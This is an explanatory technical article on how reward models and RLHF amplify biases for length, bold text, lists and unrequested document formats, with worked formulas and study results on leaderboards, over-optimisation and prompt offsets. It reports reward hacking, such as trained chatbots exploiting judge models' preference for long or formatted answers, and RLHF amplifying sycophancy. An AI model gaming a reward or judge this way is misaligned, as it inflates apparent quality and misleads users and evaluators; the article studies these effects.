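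Small coefficients were still enough to change the ranking:

| Chatbot | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for Markdown | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

AlpacaEval replaces human voters with a judge model, GPT-4 Turbo, which compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. According to Dubois and colleagues, its designers originally left length uncontrolled because people showed a similar bias towards longer answers. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit the judge's bias in ways that would probably not have worked on people. The baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was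 told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression with terms for the chatbot, the difference in answer length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero to estimate how often the chatbot would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. With this correction, the concise and detailed versions scored 41.9% and 51.6%. A 2023 version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20 places, while an open model from Snorkel, with answers more than twice as long, fell 8. The largest falls were among open models trained with RLHF, which fits the suspicion that they had exploited the judge's preference for longer answers.

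The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The Arena ranking still reflected people's own preference for long answers, so the closer match after correcting for length suggests that the judge liked length more than people did. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' counts.

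Zhang and colleagues tried a third approach, changing the scorer. They ranked eight chatbots on AlpacaEval's prompts, first with a standard reward model and then with one trained to ignore bold text and lists. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third to first, and a system built on GPT-4 Turbo rose from seventh to third. All four Llama-based chatbots fell, with Llama-3-70B dropping from second to fifth. One small Llama model still ranked above a version of GPT-4, which the researchers attribute to their Llama-based reward model favouring Llama models. They had no independent ranking to show which order was more accurate.

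Style control has since become common practice. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) extended Chatbot Arena's method to emojis and to how positive or negative an answer sounds in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that controls for length, Markdown and loading time. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, continues to add corrections. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in May 2026 it began correcting for two biases in votes that it had begun collecting during ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left and chatbots from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

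### Does a style control remove useful formatting too?

A style control removes the average benefit a chatbot gets from formatting, including the part it earns by helping readers. The regression has one coefficient for lists across all prompts, and votes for lists that make instructions easier to follow raise it as much as votes for lists that only make an answer look thorough. A chatbot that uses helpful lists more often than its rivals will therefore lose some credit it deserves.

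A chatbot's strength score still reflects how well it chooses when to use lists, even after the style terms adjust for how many it uses. If two chatbots use lists equally often, but one uses them for assembly instructions and the other for letters of condolence, their list counts balance out over many votes. The style terms then cannot explain why users prefer the first chatbot, so the difference remains in its strength score.

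Length is harder to separate from content. LMSYS notes that working through the reasoning may make an answer both longer and more accurate. The regression may then attribute some of the effect of accuracy to length. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge a related assumption, that users want to compare answers as if they were equally long. Someone who asks for a detailed travel plan may not want that.

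Separate coefficients for different kinds of prompt would help with some of this. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) reports that style affected votes differently for search answers than for ordinary chat, so the site went back to a plain Bradley–Terry ranking for search while it studied those effects. Even within one kind of prompt, a regression on votes cannot distinguish a list that helped voters from one that only impressed them. Correcting the reward model carries a similar risk. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained theirs to favour structure less, its disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, although this increase could be due to chance.

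Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. They propose scoring several qualities separately instead of asking for one overall verdict. Separate scores improved judge models' evaluations, especially on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve those of crowdworkers.

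Another option is to rely less on votes. In June 2026 Arena launched a ranking of AI agents that also draws on users' behaviour, such as whether they download the resulting file or ask the agent to try again. A download is an imperfect measure of quality, but it depends less on how an answer looks at first sight.

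## How do a few skewed comparisons become a habit of the trained model?

The reward model learns a preference for lists from the comparisons, and the policy then learns it from the reward model. Either stage of training can strengthen the preference. A format that wins 62 of 100 comparisons can end up in 98 of 100 responses, even if it adds nothing to their quality and both stages work as designed.

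### Why the reward model learns any feature that predicts the choice

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. Logistic regression gives weight to any feature that helps predict the outcome, whatever the reason.

Suppose a response's reward is a quality score plus a bonus w if it contains a list. In each comparison the two responses are equally good, and only one has a list. The Bradley–Terry loss then pushes w up or down in proportion to

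(comparisons the list won) × (1 − σ(w)) − (comparisons the list lost) × σ(w).

If lists win 62 of 100 comparisons, w rises from zero until the two terms balance at σ(w) = 0.62, where w is about 0.5. The 38 comparisons that lists lost keep the bonus from growing further. Comparisons in which both responses have a list, or neither does, have no effect on w. Similarly, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that only comparisons between a response that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user can create a reward gap between the two kinds of response.

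Lists may have won comparisons because readers found them useful, or because better chatbots use more of them. In the second case, a reward model that measured quality perfectly would give lists no bonus, but real reward models measure quality imperfectly, so part of the reward goes to the list itself. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) notes that reward models exploit surface cues that "genuinely predict the chosen response" in their training data, so a model that relies on these cues has fitted its data correctly.

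Careless labelling matters less than a bias that annotators share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that independent deviations in annotators' judgements average out, while a systematic shift can persist and enter the reward model. No one has measured how large this effect is in real systems.

Format is also easier to detect than quality, because bold text has the same markers in every response. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found signs that reward models rely on easily detected features. They tracked the gap between the two responses' scores in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. Where the gap was large, the model usually favoured the longer response, even when annotators had chosen the shorter one.

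One of their datasets, WebGPT, contains human judgements of long answers to questions. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the annotators' choice in only 55.7% of comparisons. Yet the trained reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among responses to the same prompt.

### A few hundred pairs can create a preference

Zhang and colleagues tested how little data it takes to create a format preference. They removed all examples containing the patterns under study from UltraFeedback and trained a Llama-3-8B-it reward model on the rest. They then trained further reward models on the filtered data plus a small set of matched pairs, in which the version with bold text or a list was always labelled as preferred. The table shows how often each reward model scored the version with the pattern higher in 200 test pairs.

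| Biased pairs added | Bold favoured, after adding bold pairs | List favoured, after adding list pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | Not reported | 79.5% |

The full dataset had about 71,600 pairs, so 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs. The researchers trained in batches of 128, so the average batch contained fewer than one biased pair.

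The Bradley–Terry loss helps to explain why so few biased pairs were enough. The two responses in a biased pair differ only in the pattern, so the reward model can lower its loss on that pair only by rewarding the pattern. The response with the pattern also wins every time, so the bonus for the pattern keeps growing until training ends. The rest of the data can't correct this, because the researchers had removed the examples in which a formatted response might have lost.

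Quality takes far more data to learn than format. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 ordinary comparisons predicted preferences barely better than chance. The paper used older GPT-3 models, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but the difference fits the idea that format is easier to learn.

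Adding at most 100 list pairs raised the preference for lists by 20 points, while adding the same share of bold pairs raised the preference for bold by only 3.5 points. But when Zhang and colleagues added both kinds in equal numbers, the preference for bold tended to dominate, so they used twice as many list pairs as bold pairs in a combined set. The resulting reward model favoured bold in 83% of test pairs and lists in 80%. It is unclear why bold and list pairs had such different effects.

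The experiment shows that a small, one-sided set of pairs can create a preference, but ordinary preference data is rarely so one-sided. The researchers built the test pairs in the same way as the biased training pairs, which probably made the preference easier to detect. The win rates also don't show whether the new preference could outweigh a factual error.

### What the base model may contribute

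The reward model trained without any biased pairs still favoured bold text in 57.5% of the 200 test pairs. Chance alone would produce a result at least this far from 50% about one time in 25. If the preference is real, it must come from something other than examples of bold text in the preference data.

One possible source of the formatting bias is the language model the reward model started from. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, point out that a reward model may inherit and amplify irrelevant signals in that model's internal representation. Llama-3-8B-it, the starting model here, used bold text in about 43% of its own responses.

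Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models inherit values from the language models they are built on. They gave reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every token in the vocabulary as an answer. Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom", while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love".

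To rule out differences in training data, they trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical comparisons and settings. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more in their experiments, while Zhang and colleagues' reward model was trained on at most 71,600.

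Christian and colleagues also compared the chatbots themselves, measuring how much more likely one was than the other to answer the same question with a given token. Of more than 85,000 tokens, Markdown's bold marker most distinguished a small Gemma chatbot from a small Llama chatbot, followed by "Love". Language models can therefore differ in how readily they produce bold text before anyone turns them into reward models.

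This makes inheritance a plausible explanation for the leftover preference for bold, but Christian and colleagues tested reward models only on value words, not on formatting. Alternatively, the filtered data may still have contained related features, such as headings, and the reward model may have generalised from them to bold text. Training reward models on the same filtered data from several different base models would help distinguish the two explanations.

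### How optimisation turns a small bonus into a habit

At the best possible trade-off between reward and the KL penalty for a prompt, moving a little probability from one response to another brings no gain. The quantity

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

must therefore be the same for every response. Solving for π gives

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy, π*, is thus the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. This reweighting is known as an exponential tilt. A prompt offset has no effect on it, because it multiplies all the responses to a prompt by the same factor.

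Suppose the reference model uses lists in 30% of its answers, lists are no better or worse than prose, and the reward model gives them a bonus of 0.5. The odds of a list start at 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. With β at 0.1, training multiplies them by exp(0.5 / 0.1), or about 148, which brings them to about 64 to 1. About 98% of answers then contain a list. This raises the average reward by 0.34 and adds a KL penalty of only 0.11.

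A reward model learns a bonus of 0.5 for lists when 62% of annotators choose the list. At β = 1, training would multiply the odds of a list by 62/38, the annotators' own odds of choosing one, and lists would appear in 41% of answers. Lowering β to 0.1 raises that factor to the tenth power. The policy becomes far more uniform than the annotators because the objective rewards choosing the higher-scoring format nearly every time, rather than matching how often annotators chose each format.

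The starting share matters too. If the reference model used lists in only 1% of its answers, the same bonus would bring them to 60%. Shapira and colleagues show that when optimisation is weak, the change in the share of responses with a feature is approximately

p(1 − p) × (reward gap) / β,

where p is the starting share and the reward gap is the difference in average reward between responses with and without the feature. The term p(1 − p) is largest when the model uses the feature half the time, and zero when it always or never does.

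Under stronger optimisation, the average reward can be a poor guide to whether lists will become more common. Suppose prose always scores 0, while nine lists in ten score −0.2 and the tenth scores 0.5. Lists then score 0.13 lower than prose on average. But with β at 0.1, the exponential gives the few high-scoring lists so much weight that the share of lists rises from 30% to about 87%. A test that reports only the average effect of lists would wrongly suggest that their share would fall.

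Best-of-n sampling has a similar effect. Suppose the chatbot writes five answers, each with a 30% chance of containing a list, and the bonus for lists is large enough to decide every choice. The user then sees prose only when all five answers are prose, so the share of displayed answers with a list is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The share is lower when differences in quality also affect the choice.

Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of these predictions on sycophancy. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer, they used reward models to score 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made the chosen answer more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. The same mathematics applies to any feature that a response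 either has or lacks, such as a list, though the experiment did not cover formatting.

### What happened when the biased reward models trained chatbots

Zhang and colleagues used their biased reward models in best-of-n sampling, DPO and PPO. For best-of-n, Llama-3-8B-it wrote the candidate answers. When the reward model was biased towards both bold text and lists, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n increased, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

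These increases are much smaller than in the worked example. If the bonus decided every choice and each answer had the same chance of containing bold text, choosing between just two answers would have raised the share of bold to 67%. The increases are smaller because quality also affects the reward, and probably also because a chatbot's formatting depends on the prompt. If all its answers to a request for a recipe contain a list, and none of its answers to a simple factual question do, best-of-n can't change how often lists appear. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, p(1 − p) is then close to zero for each prompt, even if the overall share of lists is near half.

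For offline DPO, Zhang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-it write five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts. A reward model picked the best and worst answers to each prompt, and they trained the model on these pairs. They did this with four reward models: one trained without the added pairs, and three biased towards bold, lists, or both. All four chatbots used more bold text and more lists than before DPO. The increase in bold was particularly strong with the bold-biased reward model.

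Even the reward model without added pairs made formatting more common. Zhang and colleagues conclude that deleting formatted examples from the reward model's training data does not fully solve the problem. The slight remaining preference for bold could explain part of the increase. But the chatbot's formatted answers may also have been better than its plain ones, in which case a reward model with no format preference would have scored them higher too.

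Zhang and colleagues compared offline and online training, starting from a version of Llama 3 with supervised fine-tuning only. Unlike Llama-3-8B-it, this version almost never used bold. They used the reward model biased towards both formats. Offline DPO used all 60,000 prompts at once, while iterative DPO used them in three rounds of 20,000, with new answers from the latest model in each round.

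| Model | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval win rate, length-controlled | MATH score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.37% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 30.0 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 31.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 30.7 |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 30.6 |

Iterative DPO made bold text about 70 times as common and more than tripled the AlpacaEval win rate, while the score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, barely changed. Some of the gain in win rate may reflect more helpful answers, but AlpacaEval's judge also favours bold text, and the length correction does not remove that bias.

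The biased pairs may not be the only cause of the heavy formatting. Zhang and colleagues also list two chatbots that other developers trained from the same starting model, using reward models with more preference data and no deliberately added bias. One, trained with iterative DPO, used bold in 41.5% of its answers, more than any other model in the table. The other, trained with PPO, used bold in only 7.9% but lists in 57.4%. Ordinary preference data can therefore produce as much formatting as deliberately biased data, and the amount varies widely between training runs.

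### Why fresh samples find the bias faster

After the first round of iterative DPO, on 20,000 prompts, the chatbot showed about as much format bias as after offline DPO on all 60,000. The starting model wrote all the answers in both cases, and tripling the number of prompts added little bias. Most of the increase in bold text came in the second and third rounds, when the chatbot learned from its own new answers.

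The starting model's rare use of bold helps explain this. If 0.37% of its answers contain bold and it writes five answers per prompt, only about 1.8% of prompts have at least one answer with bold. Across 60,000 prompts, that is about 1,100 chances to learn that bold earns more reward. Once 4% of answers contain bold, close to 20% of prompts have at least one, so a new round of 20,000 prompts provides nearly 4,000 chances. This estimate assumes bold is equally likely for every prompt, so the true numbers are probably lower, but the increase between rounds would remain.

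In iterative DPO, the reference model changes as well. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with the latest chatbot at the start of each round, so the KL penalty no longer measured the distance from the original model. In the ideal case, each round multiplies the odds of a list by exp(bonus/β), so a bonus too small to make lists dominant in one round can do so after several. With a bonus of 0.1 and β at 0.1, lists would rise from 30% of responses to 54% after one round, 76% after two and 90% after three.

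PPO also started with a weaker KL penalty than DPO in these experiments, with a coefficient of 0.01 instead of 0.1, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of fresh samples. An experiment that kept the original reference model and the penalty strength the same would show how much fresh samples contribute.

### A format can take over even when the reward ignores format

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on mathematics data that included solutions in several formats, such as short programs or ordinary prose. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Although the reward did not depend on format, the models converged on a single format, usually within the first pass through the training problems.

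In most runs, the model settled on the format in which it had been most accurate at the start. The exponential tilt predicts this, since responses in that format earn more reward on average. One model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in one program style and 28% in another, yet switched almost entirely to the second. But when the researchers doubled the amount of the first style in the pretraining data, the model settled on the first, even though its solutions in the second were more accurate at the start. Its overall accuracy then fell, so training can fail to reach the optimum that the formula describes.

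A larger KL penalty preserved some of the other formats without much loss of accuracy. By contrast, *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning taught a model to use different strategies for different types of problem, which it says diverse pretraining data makes possible. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always reduce a model to one format. When it does, the reward may have favoured the format itself or only the correct answers that came with it.

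### Length was the first well-documented case

Researchers noticed early that RLHF made answers longer, but mostly dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the reward gain came from length, using 7-billion-parameter Llama models and three preference datasets. On WebGPT, PPO lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens.

To separate length from other improvements, one study grouped answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared rewards within each band before and after training. On WebGPT, improvement within bands accounted for only 2% of the total gain, but this estimate rests on few answers because those from before and after training were rarely similar in length. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the figure was 15%. It was 27% on a dataset of conversations and 53% on a dataset of technical questions.

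They then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, which gave the highest reward to answers near a target length. Simulated annotators, based on OpenAI models, preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to those of the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for PPO with the real reward model.

Length alone can't explain the length-only model's success. Its answers averaged 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens but a win rate of only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. The simulated annotators may also have favored longer answers.

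Several of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalise padding, so RLHF no longer necessarily makes answers longer. A policy trained with a length penalty would learn to write shorter answers through the same mechanism.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when true quality falls while the reward keeps rising. Measuring it with people is expensive because it requires a huge number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by this "gold" model, then optimised against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

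They described the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. With a and b as constants fitted to each setting, the score was

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher peaks. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000.

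Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score that reinforcement learning could reach at a given distance from the starting policy. It only made training stop at a shorter distance, much like ending the run early. The researchers caution that this may depend on their training settings. If the same holds for format, a stronger penalty would reduce the use of lists only by limiting all changes, including useful ones. In a similar result on WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues found that tripling the penalty cut the average answer from 230 to 120 tokens, but simulated annotators preferred these answers to those from standard PPO only 45% of the time.

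The gold model is also a reward model, so it may have format preferences of its own. If it scores lists higher and the smaller models learn to do the same from it, a policy that writes more lists appears to improve on both scores. The experiment can reveal only errors that the gold model does not share.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO-type methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. Smaller models, and those kept closer to the reference model, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

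Gao and colleagues could not find a clear rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Beyond a KL divergence of about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, the data can't support further improvement, and more optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Doubling the useful KL divergence therefore requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score closely followed the square root of log M, both for best-of-n and for a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates the exponential tilt. They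 did not train policies or use human judgements.

The gold model supplied the labels in this experiment, so they contained no systematic error by the experiment's standard, and more comparisons brought the smaller reward models closer to the gold model. More comparisons would not correct a preference that annotators share. If lists win 62 of 100 comparisons for reasons unrelated to quality, a million more comparisons would only make the estimate of the 0.5 bonus more precise.

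## Why might a reward model favour one kind of document whatever the prompt asks for?

The format preferences discussed so far came from comparisons in which one format beat another, but a reward model might also favour a format that never competed with any other in its training data. In *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe how a reward model that has learned to rank academic papers can end up giving every paper a high reward. A chatbot trained on that reward may then write a paper when a user asks for a short brief.

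One explanation is prompt-template bias, which arises from the prompt offset, a constant that pairwise training leaves undetermined. The offset is harmless as long as it depends only on the prompt. But if the network ties it to the format of the responses, the reward model can favour that format even when the prompt asks for something else.

### Why a prompt offset is harmless by itself

Take any reward model r′ and add a constant C(x) to its reward for every response to prompt x, so that r(x, y) = r′(x, y) + C(x). For two responses to the same prompt,

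r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = r′(x, y₁) + C(x) − r′(x, y₂) − C(x) = r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂).

The Bradley–Terry loss uses only this difference, so r and r′ fit every comparison equally well, and more comparisons of this kind can't show which one is right. r and r′ also rank the responses to each prompt in the same order.

The offset also cancels in the exponential tilt, so it doesn't affect the best policy. If every response to a request for a poem earns 50 extra points, good and bad poems both get them, and the policy has no effect on how many requests for poems it receives.

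Large reward offsets between prompts can still make PPO training noisier. PPO compares each reward with a predicted reward, and the model making the prediction has to learn the offsets first. Methods that compare a response's reward with the average reward for the same prompt remove the offset exactly.

Offsets do matter when someone compares scores across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) study one such use in *Poolwise*, where a reward model picks training data from a pool of responses to many prompts. They work out where a shared shift in a prompt's scores changes the outcome:

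| Use of the scores | Effect of a prompt offset |
|---|---|
| Comparing two responses to one prompt | None |
| Best-of-n sampling | None |
| Ranking chatbots by average score on the same prompts | Cancels |
| Keeping the highest-scoring share of responses to many prompts | Changes which responses remain |
| Accepting every response above a fixed score | Changes which responses pass |

Offsets also matter when several reward models are combined, as *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out. Suppose three reward models broadly agree about the responses to a prompt, but their offsets are 0, 5 and −5. A cautious developer who uses the lowest of the three scores will always use the third model's, so the other two have no influence. *Helping or Herding?* settles the offset by adding a term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

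### How the offset could attach to a format

Wang, Shi and colleagues argue that a network that processes the prompt and the response as one continuous text will have difficulty learning an offset that depends only on the prompt. They expect it to learn one that depends on both.

Suppose every training response to a request for an academic paper is a paper, and every response to a request for a brief is a brief. The reward model could add 3 points whenever the prompt asks for a paper, or whenever the response is a paper. These two rules give identical scores on the training data. Under either rule, the 3 points cancel in every comparison, since the two responses always have the same format. The invariance proof, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski state it, covers both rules because it holds for any quantity that is constant across the responses to a prompt, whether the model computes it from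 the prompt or from what those responses have in common.

The rules differ only when the format of the response doesn't match the request. Let x_b be a request for a brief on theme b, y_b the requested brief, and y_ab an academic paper on the same theme. Wang, Shi and colleagues write the offset as C(x, ȳ), where ȳ stands for the typical response to a kind of prompt: ȳ_a for a paper and ȳ_b for a brief. The reward model prefers the unrequested paper if

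r′(x_b, y_ab) + C(x_b, ȳ_a) > r′(x_b, y_b) + C(x_b, ȳ_b).

They expect this when both texts deal with theme b, and so would earn similar rewards without the offset, but the offset is larger for papers than for briefs. A large enough offset can outweigh a difference in quality. If the brief earns 2 points and the paper 1 before offsets of 0.5 for briefs and 3 for papers, the paper scores higher, at 4 to 2.5.

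The training data lacks comparisons between a requested format and a different one under the same prompt. If it included a pair in which annotators preferred y_b to y_ab, the two offsets would no longer cancel, and shrinking the bonus for papers would lower the loss. The data would also need pairs in which annotators preferred a paper to a brief because the prompt asked for a paper. Otherwise, the reward model could lower its loss by penalising papers under every prompt, without learning to match the reward to the requested format.

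Wang, Shi and colleagues add that prompt-template bias becomes a harmless prompt offset again when the responses to each prompt are so varied that they share no format. They are concerned about data that lacks this variety, which they consider common because preference pairs are expensive to collect.

### Why would the bonus for papers be large?

The invariance proof shows that the loss permits a bonus for papers, but not that training produces one. In the previous section's simple model, where a response's reward is its quality plus a bonus w if it is a list, comparisons between two lists leave w unchanged. A separate bonus for papers would also stay at its starting value if papers were only ever compared with other papers.

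A neural network has no such separate bonus, because it uses the same parameters for many features. If annotators preferred papers with more technical detail, for example, a reward model that learned to reward technical detail would score almost any paper above almost any brief. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) makes a similar argument about Bradley–Terry training in general. If most of the preferred responses in a dataset are detailed or polite, the model may give these features more weight everywhere, including for prompts where they are irrelevant. The argument is theoretical, and the paper does not measure the effect.

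Training the reward model several times on the same data with different random seeds, and checking which formats score highest each time, would help to tell these explanations apart. If the preference comes from an offset that the loss does not constrain, the model could favour papers in one run and poems in the next. A learned preference for technical detail should favour the same formats in every run.

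Wang, Shi and colleagues also assume that the unrequested paper would score about as high as the brief without the offset. That is true only if the reward model doesn't score the paper lower for being the wrong kind of document. Reward models start from language models trained on many advertisements, papers and diaries, so they might recognise a mismatch even if none of their training pairs contains one. Experiments would be needed to find out whether they do.

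### An advertisement, a journal entry and a reflection

To test their account, Wang, Shi and colleagues built a dataset called RM-Template, with about 50,000 prompt–response pairs in 20 format categories. Each prompt asks for a particular format. They trained a reward model on it, starting from Meta's Llama-2-7b, and then gave it responses that GPT-4 had written in five different formats on the theme of a single prompt. They report three such prompts:

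| Format of the response | Prompt: advertising phrase about healthy eating | Prompt: journal entry about stargazing | Prompt: reflection on working in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech article | −3.01 | −8.18 | −1.02 |
| Advertisement | −3.15 (requested) | −7.94 | −4.21 |
| Personal insight | −7.50 | −6.37 | −1.35 (requested) |
| Dated record | −7.88 | −6.04 (requested) | −4.39 |
| Poetry | −8.50 | −5.87 | −3.88 |

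For the advertising phrase, the tech article scored 0.14 higher than the requested advertisement. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap means only a 53.5% chance that a person would prefer the article. The gap's effect on a policy would depend on how often the policy already writes tech articles. With β at 0.1, the gap multiplies the odds of an article by about 4. If the reference model answered 1% of such requests with a tech article and the rest with an advertisement, the best policy would write a tech article about 4% of the time.

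The two responses also differ in more than format. The tech article opens with "Welcome to the revolution in future dietary management" and promotes an invented product, the Smart Health Plate, so it reads like an advertisement itself. The user asked for a phrase in simple language, but both responses are whole paragraphs. A careful human judge might also have found it hard to choose between them.

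Under the journal prompt, the same reward model ranked the tech article last, more than 2 points below the requested record. The tech article scored 5.49 points higher than the poem under the advertising prompt but 2.31 points lower under the journal prompt, a swing of 7.8 points. A fixed bonus for tech articles would add the same amount to both differences, so the swing must come from something else, such as how well each text suited its prompt.

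A smaller bonus could still exist alongside that effect. Tech articles have the highest average score across the three prompts, at −4.07, a point above the next format. But the average may reflect the prompts' themes, since artificial intelligence and a plate that counts nutrients are both natural subjects for a tech article. Three prompts are too few to separate a format bonus from the effect of theme.

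In each of the three cases, the requested format came second, by 0.14, 0.17 and 0.33 points, losing twice to a tech article and once to a poem. The reward model seems to usually detect the requested format but give it slightly too little weight. This is a weaker bias than a preference for one kind of document whatever the prompt says.

### What the experiments measured

Wang, Shi and colleagues also averaged the reward for each category over the validation set. Tech articles written in response to requests for them had by far the highest average. This confirms that rewards can differ widely between categories, as the invariance proof allows. However, every response in these averages had the format its prompt requested, so the averages would be the same whether the reward model gave the bonus for the request, which is harmless, or for the article itself, which is harmful.

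The claim about trained chatbots is based on experience outside the experiments. Wang, Shi and colleagues write that RLHF tended to make models favour a specific format when they applied it to industrial products. Some of them work at Skywork AI, so they could have seen this, but they give no counts, prompts or sample outputs.

The researchers trained policies using PPO on Llama-2-7b. For these comparisons, they used reward models trained on RM-Static, a general dialogue dataset, instead of RM-Template. They tested the policies on MMLU (general knowledge), DROP (reading comprehension), BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning), TruthfulQA (resistance to common falsehoods) and MT-Bench (two-turn conversations). They also had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers. None of these tests measures how often a policy writes a different kind of document from the one requested. The paper uses them mainly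 to evaluate a proposed correction for the bias, and a better score could have many causes.

A direct test of the reward model would pair every requested format with every written format, giving 400 combinations per theme for 20 categories. The reward model would have a prompt-template bias if tech articles scored highly under all 20 requests, or a prompt offset if they scored highly only when the prompt asked for them.

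A direct test of the policy would count responses in the wrong format before and after training. Repeating the training with a reward model that had learned from cross-format pairs would show whether the missing comparisons were the cause. The starting policy also matters, because PPO can reinforce only what the policy writes. Wang, Shi and colleagues started PPO from the pretrained Llama-2-7b, which probably strays from the requested format more often than a chatbot that already follows instructions well.

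### Do reward models neglect the prompt?

If reward models make little use of prompts in general, prompt-template bias would be one symptom. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that ordinary training allows this. Most pairs of responses appear in the training data under only one prompt, so a reward model can lower its loss by learning which response in each pair is better, without using the prompt.

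Researchers tested this idea on QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model, using two of the datasets it was trained on. For each pair of responses, they measured the gap between the two rewards under the original prompt, then measured it again with random prompts from the same dataset. The gaps stayed centred on their original values.

To measure the effect for individual pairs, Mao and colleagues split the reward into two parts:

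r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y).

Here r₂ is the prompt-free reward, which depends only on the response, and r₁ is the prompt-related reward. Many splits would satisfy this equation, so they need a rule for choosing one. They set the prompt-free gap between two responses so that the prompt-related part has no overall preference between them. If Δr is the gap in the full reward and Δr₂ the gap in the prompt-free reward, the rule is

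E[σ(Δr(x, y₁, y₂) − Δr₂(y₁, y₂))] = 1/2,

where the average runs over prompts, weighted by how likely each one is given the two responses. Suppose that only two prompts are plausible, equally likely, and that the gap is 1 under one and 3 under the other. The prompt-free gap is then 2, and the prompt-related gaps are −1 and +1. The left-hand side always falls as Δr₂ rises, so a simple search finds the right value without training another model.

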